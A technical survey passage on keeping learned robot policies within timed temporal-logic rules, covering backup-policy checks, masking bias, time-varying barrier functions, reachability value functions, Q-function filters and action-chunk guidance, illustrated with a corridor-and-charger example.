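A shield computed from a safety game blocks only the actions it must. A check based on a backup policy does the same only if the backup policy succeeds from every feasible state. Otherwise, the check blocks some actions unnecessarily, as it would if it used a feasible set that was too small.

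One remedy is to simulate several backup policies and accept an action if any of them succeeds. The guarantee still holds, because a backup policy that succeeds from one state also succeeds from the next state on its own route. The rule with three regions could have one backup policy for each of the six possible orders of the regions.

In the house, task success was lower with TGPO as the backup policy than with the funnel-based policy for all three learned policies, by 12.5 percentage points for SPOC and PoliFormer and by 3.5 for Flare. Yüksel and Aksaray call it "a plausible explanation" that fewer actions pass the check under TGPO, so the learned policy's probabilities have to change more. The corridor shows that this can happen, but not that it happened in the house. They don't report the average number of passing actions or the average of −ln Z, either of which would test the explanation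 directly. The two backup policies may also have forced the robot along different routes, some with a better view of the laptop.

### The cost of each decision

The robot in the house has six navigation actions. At the first decision, the software simulates each of them for 180 steps, which takes 6 × 180 = 1,080 steps of the motion model. The simulations get shorter as the deadline approaches. If the rule stays open for the whole window, they total 6 × (180 + 179 + … + 1) = 97,740 steps.

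Each simulated step after the first also requires a decision by the backup policy. The software can simulate the six actions in parallel, but the backup policy has to make its 179 decisions for each action one after another. Yüksel and Aksaray give no running times and list scalability as future work.

The computation still grows far more slowly than in a full search. For the corridor robot at step 20, checking three actions up to the deadline takes 3 × 40 = 120 model steps, whereas a full search would cover about 10¹⁹ action sequences. The check needs less computation because it follows only one future per action, which is also why it can be too cautious. Precomputed barrier or value functions can avoid the simulation altogether.

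### What masking still gets wrong

The ideal distribution weights each action by the chance that the *learned policy* would go on to satisfy the rule by itself. The check tests whether the backup policy could do so and treats all passing actions alike, so even a perfect backup policy does not make the robot sample from the ideal distribution.

Suppose the policy gives action A a probability of 0.9 and action B a probability of 0.1. The policy would go on to satisfy the rule with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. If the backup policy can rescue the robot after either action, both actions pass the check and A keeps its probability of 0.9. The ideal weights are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B, which give A a probability of 0.009 / 0.099, or about 0.09.

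In the corridor, the difference is just as large. The policy's chance of ever reaching the charger from cell x is (1/7)ˣ, so a move towards the charger multiplies that chance by seven and a move away divides it by seven. Without a deadline, the ideal probabilities are therefore 10% for moving away, 20% for waiting and 70% for moving towards the charger, the reverse of the original ones. The 60-step deadline hardly changes these probabilities at the start, because a robot that follows them docks after about 33 steps on average. The masked robot turns back only near cell 35 and docks at step 60.

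Making the smallest change at each step does not produce the smallest change over the whole run. KL divergences add up from step to step, and each forced move towards the charger adds 2.3, so about 35 forced moves add up to roughly 80. Under the ideal distribution, the total is −ln (1/7)²⁰, or about 39.

For this robot, however, the masked behaviour may be better. It spends the available time searching for the remote, whereas the ideal distribution mostly sends the robot straight to the charger. The ideal distribution reproduces the runs in which the policy happens to dock by itself, and a policy that was never given the rule has no particular skill at docking by itself.

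The case for the ideal distribution is stronger in language models, since a text's probability is a rough guide to its quality. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed the distortion with a grammar that accepts only 00000 and five-digit binary strings that start with 1. When asked for a string ending in 1, a model produced one about 90% of the time without the grammar, but only 30% of the time with masking. The masked model chose 0 as the first digit about half the time, after which the only valid string was 00000.

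Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Parser Already Knows* that, if every digit is equally likely, the ideal distribution gives each of the 17 valid strings a probability of 1/17, while masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the same bias affects speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation.

Park and colleagues call the missing factor, the chance of a valid continuation, *expected future grammaticality*. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and generates many complete texts. After each one, it lowers its estimate of this chance for beginnings that have led mostly to invalid text. They prove that the estimates converge to the correct values, but convergence can be slow. On one programming problem, 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 under masking. On another,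 ASAp produced 69 correct samples, compared with 363 under masking. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* attributes the slowness to ASAp having to encounter each error before it can rule it out.

Later methods reduce this cost in different ways:

- Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, start from a valid text, cut it at a random point and generate a new ending with masking. They accept or reject the new version according to how likely the model finds it. Every version is valid, and repeated revision converges to the ideal distribution.
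- Özgü and colleagues train a small model, SHIM, to estimate the missing factor from the state of the grammar parser and the candidate token. The training data are 1,000 unconstrained texts per grammar, labelled valid or invalid. On average, the main versions of SHIM had a KL divergence from the ideal distribution four to five times lower than masking and about ten times lower than ASAp. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, whereas ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

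Neither approach is easy to apply to a robot. Revising a text means discarding an ending and writing another, but a robot can't undo its moves. It could revise a simulated run instead, but the software would then have to generate the camera images that the policy would receive. SHIM's approach doesn't revise, but it needs examples of success. In the test with three regions, none of the 600 runs without the check satisfied the rule, so a model trained on them would have only failures to learn from.

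## Can the time left be built into a barrier or value function?

Simulating a backup policy shows whether the robot can still meet its deadline from one particular state. Control engineers also look for a function b(x, t) of state x and time t that is non-negative wherever the robot can still meet the deadline. Once they have it, the software only needs to predict one step ahead and evaluate b at the predicted state, because the value of b depends on the whole remaining window.

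In the corridor example, slack is a function with the time left built in. If SafeDec's hard mask checked the slack of the predicted next state, it would turn the robot round at cell 40 at step 20, because waiting or moving away would make the slack negative.

Finding the function is harder when the robot has momentum, walls around it or a moving target. Engineers design *barrier functions* by hand as formulas, while a computer calculates *value functions* numerically or learns them from simulated data.

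### Barriers with a clock

A control barrier function h(x) is non-negative inside a region that the robot must not leave. It applies to robots that move continuously according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the motion without any input and g(x)u is the effect of the control input u. The controller may choose only inputs for which

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

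where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often α(h) = γh for some constant γ. Far inside the region, h may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so the robot never crosses.

For the rule "never enter the bedroom", h can be 49.5 − x. If the robot directly controls its speed u away from the charger, the condition becomes u ≤ γ(49.5 − x). With γ = 0.5, the robot can drive at 1 cell per step up to position 47.5 and then has to slow down, reaching 0.5 cells per step at position 48.5.

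This barrier takes no account of time. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, used barriers b(x, t) that change with time, for which the control must satisfy

∂b/∂x · (f(x) + g(x)u) + ∂b/∂t ≥ −α(b(x, t)).

The added term ∂b/∂t is the rate at which b changes while the robot stands still. This rate is negative when a deadline approaches. The left side of the inequality is the total rate of change of b, so if b starts at zero or above and the inequality always holds, b stays at zero or above.

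In one of their examples, a robot starts at (0, 0) and has to be within 5 units of the point (10, 0) at some time between 5 and 15. The barrier is

b(x, t) = 10 − t/3 − (distance from x to (10, 0)).

The barrier describes a disc around the target whose radius shrinks from 10 at the start to 5 at time 15. A robot that stays inside the disc satisfies the rule. But this robot starts on the edge, so it has to approach at a speed of at least 1/3 from the beginning. In a second example with the same target, Lindemann and Dimarogonas use a radius of 20 − t. The robot then starts inside the disc, with b = 10, and can delay its departure, but it may have to move at speed 1 later. The designer has to choose between such barriers, and a poor choice restricts the robot unnecessarily.

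To combine p requirements with "and", they replace the minimum of the barriers b₁, …, b_p by a smooth function that is never larger:

b = −ln( exp(−b₁) + … + exp(−b_p) ).

If this b is non-negative, so is every individual barrier. However, the combined barrier is somewhat conservative. If two barriers both equal 0.5, then b = 0.5 − ln 2 ≈ −0.19, so the combined barrier excludes a state that both requirements allow.

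The controller also drops each barrier when its time window ends. Otherwise, a robot required to be near the origin by time 15 and near (100, 100) from time 55 would have two barriers that no position could satisfy at once.

At each moment, a *quadratic program* finds the smallest input that satisfies the inequality. A quadratic program minimises a squared quantity under linear constraints, which computers can do quickly. In one simulation, five robots completed all the joint tasks on a 90-second list, and solving the program took 5 milliseconds on average, half the time between two control decisions. To correct a learned policy, the program can minimise the change to the policy's action instead of the size of the input.

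Lindemann and Dimarogonas assume that inputs have no upper limit, so a robot can wait until the last moment and still arrive on time. For a robot with a top speed, the quadratic program may have no solution exactly when the deadline is at risk. Their method also excludes some rules that combine a target with an obstacle. If the obstacle is directly between the robot and the target, the two barriers can pull equally hard in opposite directions, and the program may again have no solution.

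Later work removed some of these restrictions. *Control Barrier Functions with Actuation Constraints under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Buyukkocak, Aksaray and Yazıcıoğlu, 2022) accounts for input limits. *Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions* (Wiltz and Dimarogonas, 2022) adds "or", which the 2019 rules could not contain. *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) addresses STL as a whole. *Safety-Critical Control Under Timed Reach–Avoid Specifications* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs the time-varying set during the run from the predicted motion of a backup controller, so nobody has to design it beforehand.

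### The corridor with a disturbance

For a robot with a top speed, a natural barrier is the time left minus the time the trip could take. Suppose the corridor robot moves continuously at up to u_max cells per step, while an uneven floor pushes it by up to d_max cells per step in either direction. Its guaranteed speed towards the charger is u_max − d_max, which gives

b(x, t) = 60 − t − x / (u_max − d_max).

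Without a disturbance and with a top speed of 1, b equals the slack, which starts at 60 − 20 = 40. If d_max is 0.2, the guaranteed speed is 0.8, so the 20 cells may take up to 25 steps and b starts at 60 − 25 = 35.

Each step spent moving away at speed 1 uses one step of time and adds 1/0.8 = 1.25 steps to the trip back, so b falls by 2.25 per step. It reaches zero after about 15.6 steps instead of 20. If the floor also pushes the robot away, b reaches zero after 14 steps.

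The barrier inequality makes the robot slow down before that. If u is the speed away from the charger, the inequality is −1.25u − 1 ≥ −γb, or u ≤ 0.8(γb − 1). With γ = 0.5, it gives the following limits on u.

| Barrier value b | Motion the inequality allows |
|---|---|
| 4.5 or more | away from the charger at up to full speed |
| 3 | away at no more than 0.4 |
| 2 | waiting, or moving towards the charger |
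| 1 | towards the charger at 0.4 or more |
| 0 | towards the charger at 0.8 or more |

A policy that always drives away at full speed first reaches this limit after about 13.6 steps. If the floor does not push the robot, it then slows down, turns round near cell 34 at about step 15, and arrives just before step 60. A smaller γ would make the robot turn back earlier.

### Several targets that move

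*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses barriers of this form to correct a policy while it is still learning. The robot has to visit several targets, some of which move along paths it does not know in advance. It can measure each target's position and current speed, and it knows each target's top speed.

They replace the distance to a target with a worst-case distance,

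current distance + (target's top speed) × (time left for the visit).

Suppose the corridor's charger sits on a cart that moves at up to 0.1 cells per step. From cell 20 with 60 steps left, the worst-case distance is 20 + 6 = 26 cells, and b is 60 − 26/0.8 = 27.5. This is cautious because it includes the distance the cart could move away over all 60 steps. A robot that set off at once would gain at least 0.7 cells per step on the cart and catch it within 29 steps, leaving about 31 steps to spare.

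With several targets, the robot needs an order in which to visit them, and each target in the sequence gets its own barrier. For the i-th target it is

bᵢ = (time left for target i) − (worst-case length of the route through targets 1 to i) / (u_max − d_max).

The route's length is measured from the robot and includes the worst-case distance from each target to the next, which runs from the least favourable point of one region to the nearest point of the next. The time left used for target i is the shortest time left among target i and all later targets, because the robot must finish with target i before it can visit the later ones. The controller always enforces the smallest of the barriers.

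Suppose the corridor robot has to visit a shelf at cell 30 by step 40 and the charger by step 60, neither of which moves. With a guaranteed speed of 0.8, the two possible orders give these barriers at the start:

| Order | Shelf | Charger |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf, then charger | 40 − 10/0.8 = 27.5 | 60 − (10 + 30)/0.8 = 10 |
| Charger, then shelf | 40 − (20 + 30)/0.8 = −22.5 | 40 − 20/0.8 = 15 |

Only the order that starts with the shelf is feasible. The charger's barrier is then the smallest, so its deadline, though later, limits how long the robot can wander.

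Yüksel and colleagues take their method for finding a feasible order from earlier work on planning. If a rule requires regular visits, they prefer orders with fewer visits, which leave the learner more time to explore. The software removes a target from the sequence once the robot has reached it. If the rule then allows a choice, such as between two chargers, the software picks the one with the higher barrier value.

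### Correcting the learner's action

At each step the learned policy proposes a velocity u_RL, and a quadratic program computes the correction u that minimises

‖u‖² + K·ε,

subject to two constraints. The corrected velocity u_RL + u must not exceed the robot's top speed, and it must satisfy

∂b/∂x · (u_RL + u) + (effect of the targets' current motion on b) + ∂b/∂t + α(b) ≥ −ε.

The number ε ≥ 0 relaxes the barrier inequality when the robot can't move fast enough to satisfy it. Because K is large, the program uses a positive ε only in that case.

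Yüksel and colleagues prove that if b starts at zero or above and α(b) = γb, then b never falls below −ε/γ. They read this as a limit on lateness, so with γ = 0.5 and ε = 1 the robot would arrive at most 2 steps late. But the program chooses a new ε at every step, and the theorem sets no upper limit on it, so the bound can't be used to predict before a run how late the robot might be.

The proof also does not appear to cover the disturbance. The barrier uses the guaranteed speed to allow time for it, but the inequality in the quadratic program contains only the intended velocity. Suppose the corridor floor keeps pushing the robot away from the charger at 0.2 while the policy also commands it to drive away. At b = 0 with γ = 0.5, the program requires a speed of 0.8 towards the charger, but the robot achieves only 0.6, so b becomes negative. It levels off at −0.5, where the program requires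 full speed, so the robot can arrive about half a step late even though ε was zero throughout. Subtracting the disturbance's worst-case effect, here 0.25, from the left side of the inequality would close this gap.

### Results with moving chargers

Both simulations used Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with episodes of 300 steps and ten independent training runs. The learner earned reward for reaching a goal region and staying there, but none for satisfying the rule. Every episode started from a state with a feasible order of targets.

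| | Regular charging | Two visits and charging |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps | reach target 1 within 60 steps and stay for 10; reach target 2 between steps 150 and 180 and stay for 10; visit a moving charger in every window of 110 steps |
| Movement of the targets | back and forth along roads | targets 1 and 2 at random, charger in a circle |
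| Rule satisfied during learning | 99.56% | 95.2% |

These rates equal about one failure in 230 episodes and one in 21. They cover the whole of training, including the early episodes, when the policy had learned little. The constrained learners earned less reward than an unconstrained one, particularly under the second rule, because they spent more time travelling to the targets.

According to Yüksel and colleagues, the failures were mostly late arrivals, which occurred when the speed limit forced the program to relax the inequality. They don't report how late the robot was. The speed limit doesn't fully explain the late arrivals. If a robot with b = 0 heads for its next target at full speed, the formula for b keeps its value from falling, even if the target flees and the disturbance pushes the robot back. A robot that starts with a feasible order should therefore never need to be late for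 a visit. The missing disturbance term and the simulation's separate time steps are two possible causes, but the published results can't confirm either.

The formula also assumes the robot can immediately move in any direction. Yüksel and Aksaray's household robot has to turn first, and a wall may lie between it and the charger. A straight-line distance would then make b too high, and the check would accept actions that leave the robot unable to meet the deadline. Yüksel and colleagues suggest adding the time needed for turning, but leave a full treatment of other kinds of motion to future work.

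### Computing the function on a grid

For robots with more complicated motion, a computer can calculate the function from a motion model. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* does this by working backwards from the deadline, much like the feasible-set calculation, but it stores a number for each state instead of a yes or no. *Signal Temporal Logic meets Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2018) showed how to apply it to STL.

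They translate "φ until ψ" into the problem of reaching the states where ψ is true while staying in those where φ is true. "Always φ" becomes the problem of avoiding the states where φ is false. The value of a state is the highest robustness that the robot can guarantee from there, whatever the disturbance does. For the charger rule in the original corridor, with whole steps and no disturbance, the calculation for a robot that has not docked is

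v(x, 60) = 0.5 − x

v(x, k) = max{ 0.5 − x, max over actions a of v(x + a, k + 1) }.

The value is 0.5 in cell 40 at step 20. In cell 41 at step 21, just past the point of no return, it is −1.5. In continuous time, a differential equation replaces the recursion, and the software solves it on a grid of states.

This value is less informative than slack while the robot can still meet the deadline. It is 0.5 at the start, when the robot has 40 steps to spare, and also in cell 40 at step 20, when the robot has none. A filter based on this value interferes only at the edge of the feasible set.

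Chen and colleagues use the value function to define a *least-restrictive* set of controllers. The robot may use any input while the value is above a chosen threshold, but at the threshold it may use only inputs that keep the value from falling. If the value is already negative, the same restriction keeps it from falling further.

When two requirements apply together, the inputs allowed for one may not overlap with those allowed for the other. Chen and colleagues therefore compute the value function for one requirement first and then allow only the inputs that satisfy it when they compute the next. They leave open how much the order matters.

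The method was tested on overtaking. An autonomous car behind a slow car had 25 seconds either to pass it or to settle in behind it, and always had to be able to return to the right lane within 5 seconds. Another car in the left lane, which could vary its speed, was treated as the disturbance. The computation took about 8 hours on a laptop. In the experiments, which used small wheeled robots in place of cars, the autonomous robot waited until the robot in the left lane had passed a certain point and then overtook. If the robot in the left lane was too slow, the autonomous one stayed behind the slow one. The point at which overtaking became safe followed from the value function and was not programmed in. The coarse grid caused some erratic steering.

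The overtaking problem has five dimensions: the car's two position coordinates, its heading, its speed and the position of the car in the left lane. Chen and colleagues give five as the practical limit, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10 billion points in five dimensions and a trillion in six.

### The policy that never arrives

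A correct value function can still lead to a policy that never completes its task. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) shows this with a system that has two states, 0 and 1. Each action chooses the next state, and the task is to reach state 1 eventually, with no deadline.

They use a *Q function*, which gives the best robustness the system can still achieve after an action. State 1 is always one step away, so Q is 1 whether the system goes to state 1 now or stays in state 0 and goes later. A greedy policy, which always takes an action with the highest Q, may choose to stay in state 0. The next decision is the same, so the system can stay there forever. The final robustness is then 0 instead of 1, even though every action had the highest Q. Without its deadline, the charger rule has the same problem, because at every cell all three actions leave the robot able to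 dock later.

The fix is to add a timer t to the state. The timer decreases by one at every step, and the system has to satisfy the rule before it drops below zero. So and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to an "until" with the time window [0, t₀], where t₀ is the timer's starting value. They then choose the shortest timer that still allows the best robustness. In the two-state system, the shortest such timer from state 0 is 1. Staying in state 0 uses up the timer and has a Q of 0, while moving to state 1 has a Q of 1, so the greedy policy moves. For the corridor robot at cell 20, the shortest timer is 20, and the robot drives straight to the charger.

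For more complex rules, So and colleagues define the value and Q functions over the whole history of states, because the best action can depend on what the robot has already done, such as whether it has collected a key. They build policies for complex rules out of policies for simpler ones. For example, if a rule requires the robot to keep returning to several places, the policy visits them repeatedly in a fixed order, so the robot never stops returning to any of them. Their construction covers many combinations of "always", "until" and "or", but not every formula. It can't handle a rule that at every moment requires either p₁, or p₂ at some later time followed by p₃.

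### Turning the Q function into a filter

The filter accepts the learned policy's action if its Q value, given the history, is zero or more. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q value. The values at cell 40 at step 20, with the 60-step deadline, are as follows.

| Action | Closest cell to the charger still reachable | Q | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the charger | 0 | 0.5 | accepts |
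| Wait | 1 | −0.5 | replaces |
| Away from the charger | 2 | −1.5 | replaces |

So and colleagues prove that if an acceptable action exists at the start, the filter keeps the rule achievable at every later step, whatever the learned policy proposes. The filter is also least restrictive, meaning that it replaces an action only when no continuation from that action could satisfy the rule, as a shield computed from a safety game does.

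Keeping a rule achievable does not ensure that it is satisfied. Without a deadline, the filter would never stop the corridor robot from driving away, since the robot could always come back later. A second theorem shows that every filtered run satisfies the rule if staying achievable forever implies that the rule is satisfied. So and colleagues show that this condition holds if the formula has no "until" or if every "until" has a finite time window. "Eventually" counts as a form of "until", so giving the corridor robot a deadline makes the guarantee possible, though it also makes the task harder.

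Like any check of a timed rule, the filter needs the robot's position and either the history or both the running timer and the robot's progress.

In the drone experiment, a small Crazyflie quadcopter had to reach a worksite within 50 steps, keep returning to places with wood and a saw, collect a key before passing through any door, and avoid obstacles throughout. In place of the learned policy, So and colleagues used a simpler one that tried only to reach the worksite. They modelled the room as a grid and sent the drone from one cell centre to the next. They tested the policy without a filter, with a filter that enforced only obstacle avoidance, and with a filter that enforced the whole rule. The drone satisfied the rule only with the full filter, and crashed or got trapped in the other two cases.

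A simulation with two robots gave a similar result. The robots had to stay exactly two cells apart while they collected tools and reached a worksite within 60 steps, but one robot's policy only sent it to fetch coffee or tea. With the full filter, the pair completed the task. With a filter that enforced only spacing and wall avoidance, they deadlocked, because those requirements did not force either robot to make progress.

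These demonstrations show individual runs and give no success rates. Their rules also contain parts without a deadline, such as the repeated visits, so the result about finite time windows does not guarantee that a filtered run satisfies those rules. The result does cover a rule like F[0,60] *charger*, but neither experiment tests such a rule on its own.

### Learned value functions

A neural network can approximate a value function in more dimensions than a grid can handle. *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis* (2026) applies this approach to STL. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural value function on a full-scale car, modelled with eight state variables. The network also takes the shape of the track ahead and the assumed tyre grip as inputs. At each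 decision, the filter tests 129 possible control inputs. Among those that keep the predicted value high enough, it applies the one closest to the driver's command. If none do, a learned recovery policy takes over.

In simulation on 11 tracks not used in training, an unfiltered controller left the track in every run, while the filtered one never did. On a real test area, a professional driver tried to leave the marked track, and the filter prevented it in every session. The only rule was to stay on the track, so these tests provide little evidence of how accurately a network can learn the time needed to meet a deadline.

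Sahin and colleagues call their learned function "an uncertified certificate", because a network that is slightly wrong may give a positive value to a state from which the requirement can no longer be met. Designers can use statistical tests to estimate the size of these errors and add a safety margin, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability. For a deadline, the margin is easy to interpret if the network estimates slack. If its estimates are never more than 3 steps too high, the filter can require an estimated slack of at least 3.

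| Approach | What it needs | Work at each decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built barrier (Lindemann and Dimarogonas; Yüksel and colleagues) | simple motion and a suitable formula | one quadratic program | walls, turning and momentum can make the formula wrong |
| Value function on a grid (Chen and colleagues; So and colleagues) | a motion model with up to about five dimensions | looking up stored values | cost grows exponentially with dimension |
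| Learned value function (Sahin and colleagues) | a simulator and training | evaluating a network for each candidate input | errors in the network remove the strict guarantee |

For a household robot with a fixed floor plan, a grid may be enough. The robot's state has three dimensions, two for position and one for heading. For one deadline on a 10 by 10 metre floor, the grid has about 18 million entries, which fit in an ordinary computer's memory. The same grid can filter any learned policy in that house, as long as the furniture and the deadline rule stay the same. A person walking around adds at least two dimensions, which brings the problem to the practical limit of five.

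## What if the policy outputs a whole trajectory instead of one action?

Many recent robot policies predict a short sequence of actions, called an *action chunk*, from each observation. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the policy predicts another. ACT, which learned fine two-handed tasks by imitation, and Diffusion Policy popularised this approach, according to *PACE* (2026). General-purpose models such as π0 and π0.5 adopted it later. These are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

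Since a chunk contains the robot's next several actions, software can compute the resulting trajectory and score it against a timed rule. But most chunks are much shorter than a 60-step deadline, so the software has to account for the time already used and what the rule still requires in every new plan.

### How a policy generates a chunk

A *diffusion policy* starts with random numbers in place of the actions and removes the noise in several steps. Each step computes

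aᵏ⁻¹ = μ(aᵏ, s, k) + σₖ · ε,

where aᵏ is the noisy chunk with k steps to go, s is the robot's current state, μ is the network's cleaner version of the chunk, and σₖ · ε is a small amount of fresh noise.

A *flow-matching policy* also starts with noise, but its network outputs a velocity v that determines how the whole chunk changes. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) uses a version of π0.5 that produces a chunk A of ten actions in ten updates, A ← A − v(A, o)/10, where o is the observation.

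*What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) distinguishes the *prediction horizon*, the number of actions in a chunk, from the *execution horizon*, the number the robot carries out before the policy plans again. A short execution horizon lets the robot react sooner but takes more computation and causes more switches between separately generated chunks. *ChunkTrust* (2026) analyses π0 with both horizons set to 50 actions.

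If the corridor policy output all 60 actions at once, software could draw complete plans, check each one against F[0,60] *charger* and keep the first that satisfies it. This would sample from the ideal distribution exactly, because it discards the violating plans and leaves the proportions of the others unchanged. But with the corridor policy's probabilities, only about one plan in 8 × 10¹⁶ reaches the charger. A robot that carried out all 60 actions without a new observation also couldn't react if it passed the remote.

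### A 60-step deadline in 10-step chunks

With ten actions per chunk, the first chunk that extends to step 60 starts at step 50. By then, a robot that has driven away from the charger since the start is at cell 70. The software detects the problem nine steps earlier than a one-step mask would, but 29 steps after the point of no return.

As with single actions, the software has to shorten the window as time passes and record whether the robot has docked.

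It also needs a condition on where each chunk ends. If a chunk starts at step t and ends at cell x with the robot still undocked, the slack is 60 − (t + 10) − x. The slack can't be negative, so x must be at most 50 − t. The table shows a robot that moves away from the charger for as long as this condition allows.

| Chunk starts at step | Robot's cell | Rule still open | Highest cell where the chunk may end | Cell where it ends |
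|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | F[0,60] *charger* | 50 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | F[0,50] *charger* | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 40 | F[0,40] *charger* | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | F[0,30] *charger* | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 20 | F[0,20] *charger* | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | F[0,10] *charger* | 0 | 0 |

Checking the last state in the chunk is enough for this rule, because if the robot can still arrive in time from there, it could also do so from every earlier state. The policy may therefore safely replan after only five actions.

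Standard chunking methods do not carry over any of this. *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) lists eight methods that make a new chunk continue smoothly from the last one, but they preserve the motion, not progress on a rule. An experiment in *TGPO* (2025), the source of one of the backup policies in the simulated house, shows how much tracking that progress matters. Its policies receive a step counter and flags for the completed parts of an STL task. Removing the flags lowered the success rate by 41.48%, and removing the counter as well left it at 11.43%.

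### Optimising over the whole window

Control engineers carried unfinished rules from plan to plan long before action chunks became common. In *model predictive control* (MPC), the controller computes the best sequence of inputs up to a horizon, applies the first, and solves the problem again from the new state. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017), which extends a 2014 conference paper, translates STL rules into constraints on this optimization.

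For each predicate and step, they add a binary variable z(t) that must be 1 if the predicate is true and 0 if it is false. For *charger*, two inequalities enforce this:

0.5 − x(t) ≤ M · z(t) − ε

x(t) − 0.5 ≤ M · (1 − z(t)) − ε

Here M is a very large number and ε a very small one. At cell 20, setting z(t) = 1 would turn the second line into 19.5 ≤ −ε, which is false, so z(t) has to be 0. At cell 0, the first line rules out z(t) = 0. The deadline then becomes

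z(0) + z(1) + … + z(60) ≥ 1.

Together with the equations of motion, this is a *mixed-integer linear program*, for which standard solvers exist.

The planning horizon must be at least as long as the formula's. At each new step, the program includes the past states and inputs as constants. If the corridor robot docked at step 25, z(25) = 1 already satisfies the sum, so the sum no longer constrains the rest of the plan.

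If the model is exact, the unused part of the last plan remains a solution at the next step. So if a plan that meets the deadline exists at step 0, one exists at every later step, and the finished run satisfies the rule. For rules that repeat forever, such as "always dock within the next 60 steps", Raman and colleagues prove only that the run satisfies the rule if the solver finds a solution at every step, and their proof assumes exact predictions of all disturbances.

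When no solution exists, they suggest accepting a slightly negative robustness. For a deadline, this relaxes where the robot must be, but not when it must be there. For example, allowing any robustness above −2 would let the corridor robot stop at cell 2 by step 60, but would not let it dock two steps late.

Solving mixed-integer programs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The number of binary variables grows with the horizon times the number of predicates. The corridor deadline needs 61 binary variables. A rectangular region takes four predicates, so visiting three such regions within 180 steps needs 3 × 4 × 181 = 2,172. Rules that use only linear predicates, "and" and "always" need no binary variables. "Never enter the bedroom" is such a rule in the corridor, since it requires only x < 49.5 at every step. Keeping out of a rectangular room normally does need binary variables,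 because it takes an "or": the robot has to be beyond at least one of the four sides. So does "eventually", which is an "or" over possible arrival times.

Raman and colleagues timed a solver on four formulas over 30 steps, without equations of motion. The solver took 0.22 seconds to find a plan that satisfied a formula with several nested "eventually" operators, but 239 seconds with an encoding that also computes robustness. The other three took less than 0.14 seconds with either encoding. In a heating example with 24 half-hour steps, solving took 0.15 seconds, which is easily fast enough to control a building's heating.

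Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation required. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables* (2022) proposes a more efficient encoding, and *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants* (2026) aims to avoid integers altogether. With a learned policy, there is the further difficulty that a task like "find the remote" is hard to write as a cost function over camera images. The program would therefore have to start from the policy's chunk and look for the smallest change that satisfies the rule.

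### Steering the chunk while it forms

Robustness can also influence the chunk as the policy generates it. *Guidance* adds a term to each denoising step,

aᵏ⁻¹ = μ(aᵏ, s, k) + λ · ∇J + σₖ · ε,

where J is the robustness of the trajectory that the chunk would produce, ∇J is the direction of change in the actions that raises it fastest, and λ sets the strength.

Suppose a robot at position 3 has four steps left to reach the charger and can choose any speed up to 1. The unfinished chunk contains the movements −0.7, −0.5, −0.6 and −0.6, which end at position 0.6 with robustness −0.1. Every action affects the final position equally, so with λ = 0.1, guidance changes each by −0.1. The chunk now ends at 0.2 with robustness 0.3.

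Computing J requires predicted states, which many policies do not output. In *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026) get these states from a separate *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to drop a can into a box while keeping it within 5 degrees of upright. Guidance reduced violations from 84% to 4% of 50 runs, and the guided arm completed its task every time. Choosing the best of several unguided chunks only reduced violations to 82%.

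This "always" rule is much easier to guide than a distant deadline, because every chunk shows whether the can tilts. For the corridor robot at cell 40 at step 20, the gradient is zero if J includes the past because, as with SafeDec's soft reweighting, nothing the robot can do within the chunk brings it closer to the charger than it was at the start. If J covers only the chunk, as in Zoellner and colleagues' method, and the chunk moves away from the charger, the closest position comes right after the first action, so guidance corrects only that action. The guidance is also equally strong at step 0 and step 20. Using the slack at the end of the chunk, and only when it is negative, would avoid these problems.

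Zoellner and colleagues say that most STL guidance is limited in handling long-horizon rules. They propose training the world model to predict progress on the rule instead of the next physical state.

### Correcting the chunk with hard constraints

English and colleagues solve an optimisation problem during generation instead of adding a gradient. They argue that existing safety measures for VLAs "only prevent collisions caused by the robot's next action", which leads to large corrections at the last moment. (They count SafeDec among the methods that correct a finished action, although it masks actions before the policy samples one.)

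After each of the ten updates, their software predicts the gripper's next ten positions. Let Bⱼ be its clearance from an obstacle at position j, less a margin of 1 centimetre. The chunk must satisfy

Bⱼ ≥ (1 − γ) · Bⱼ₋₁ for j = 1 to 10.

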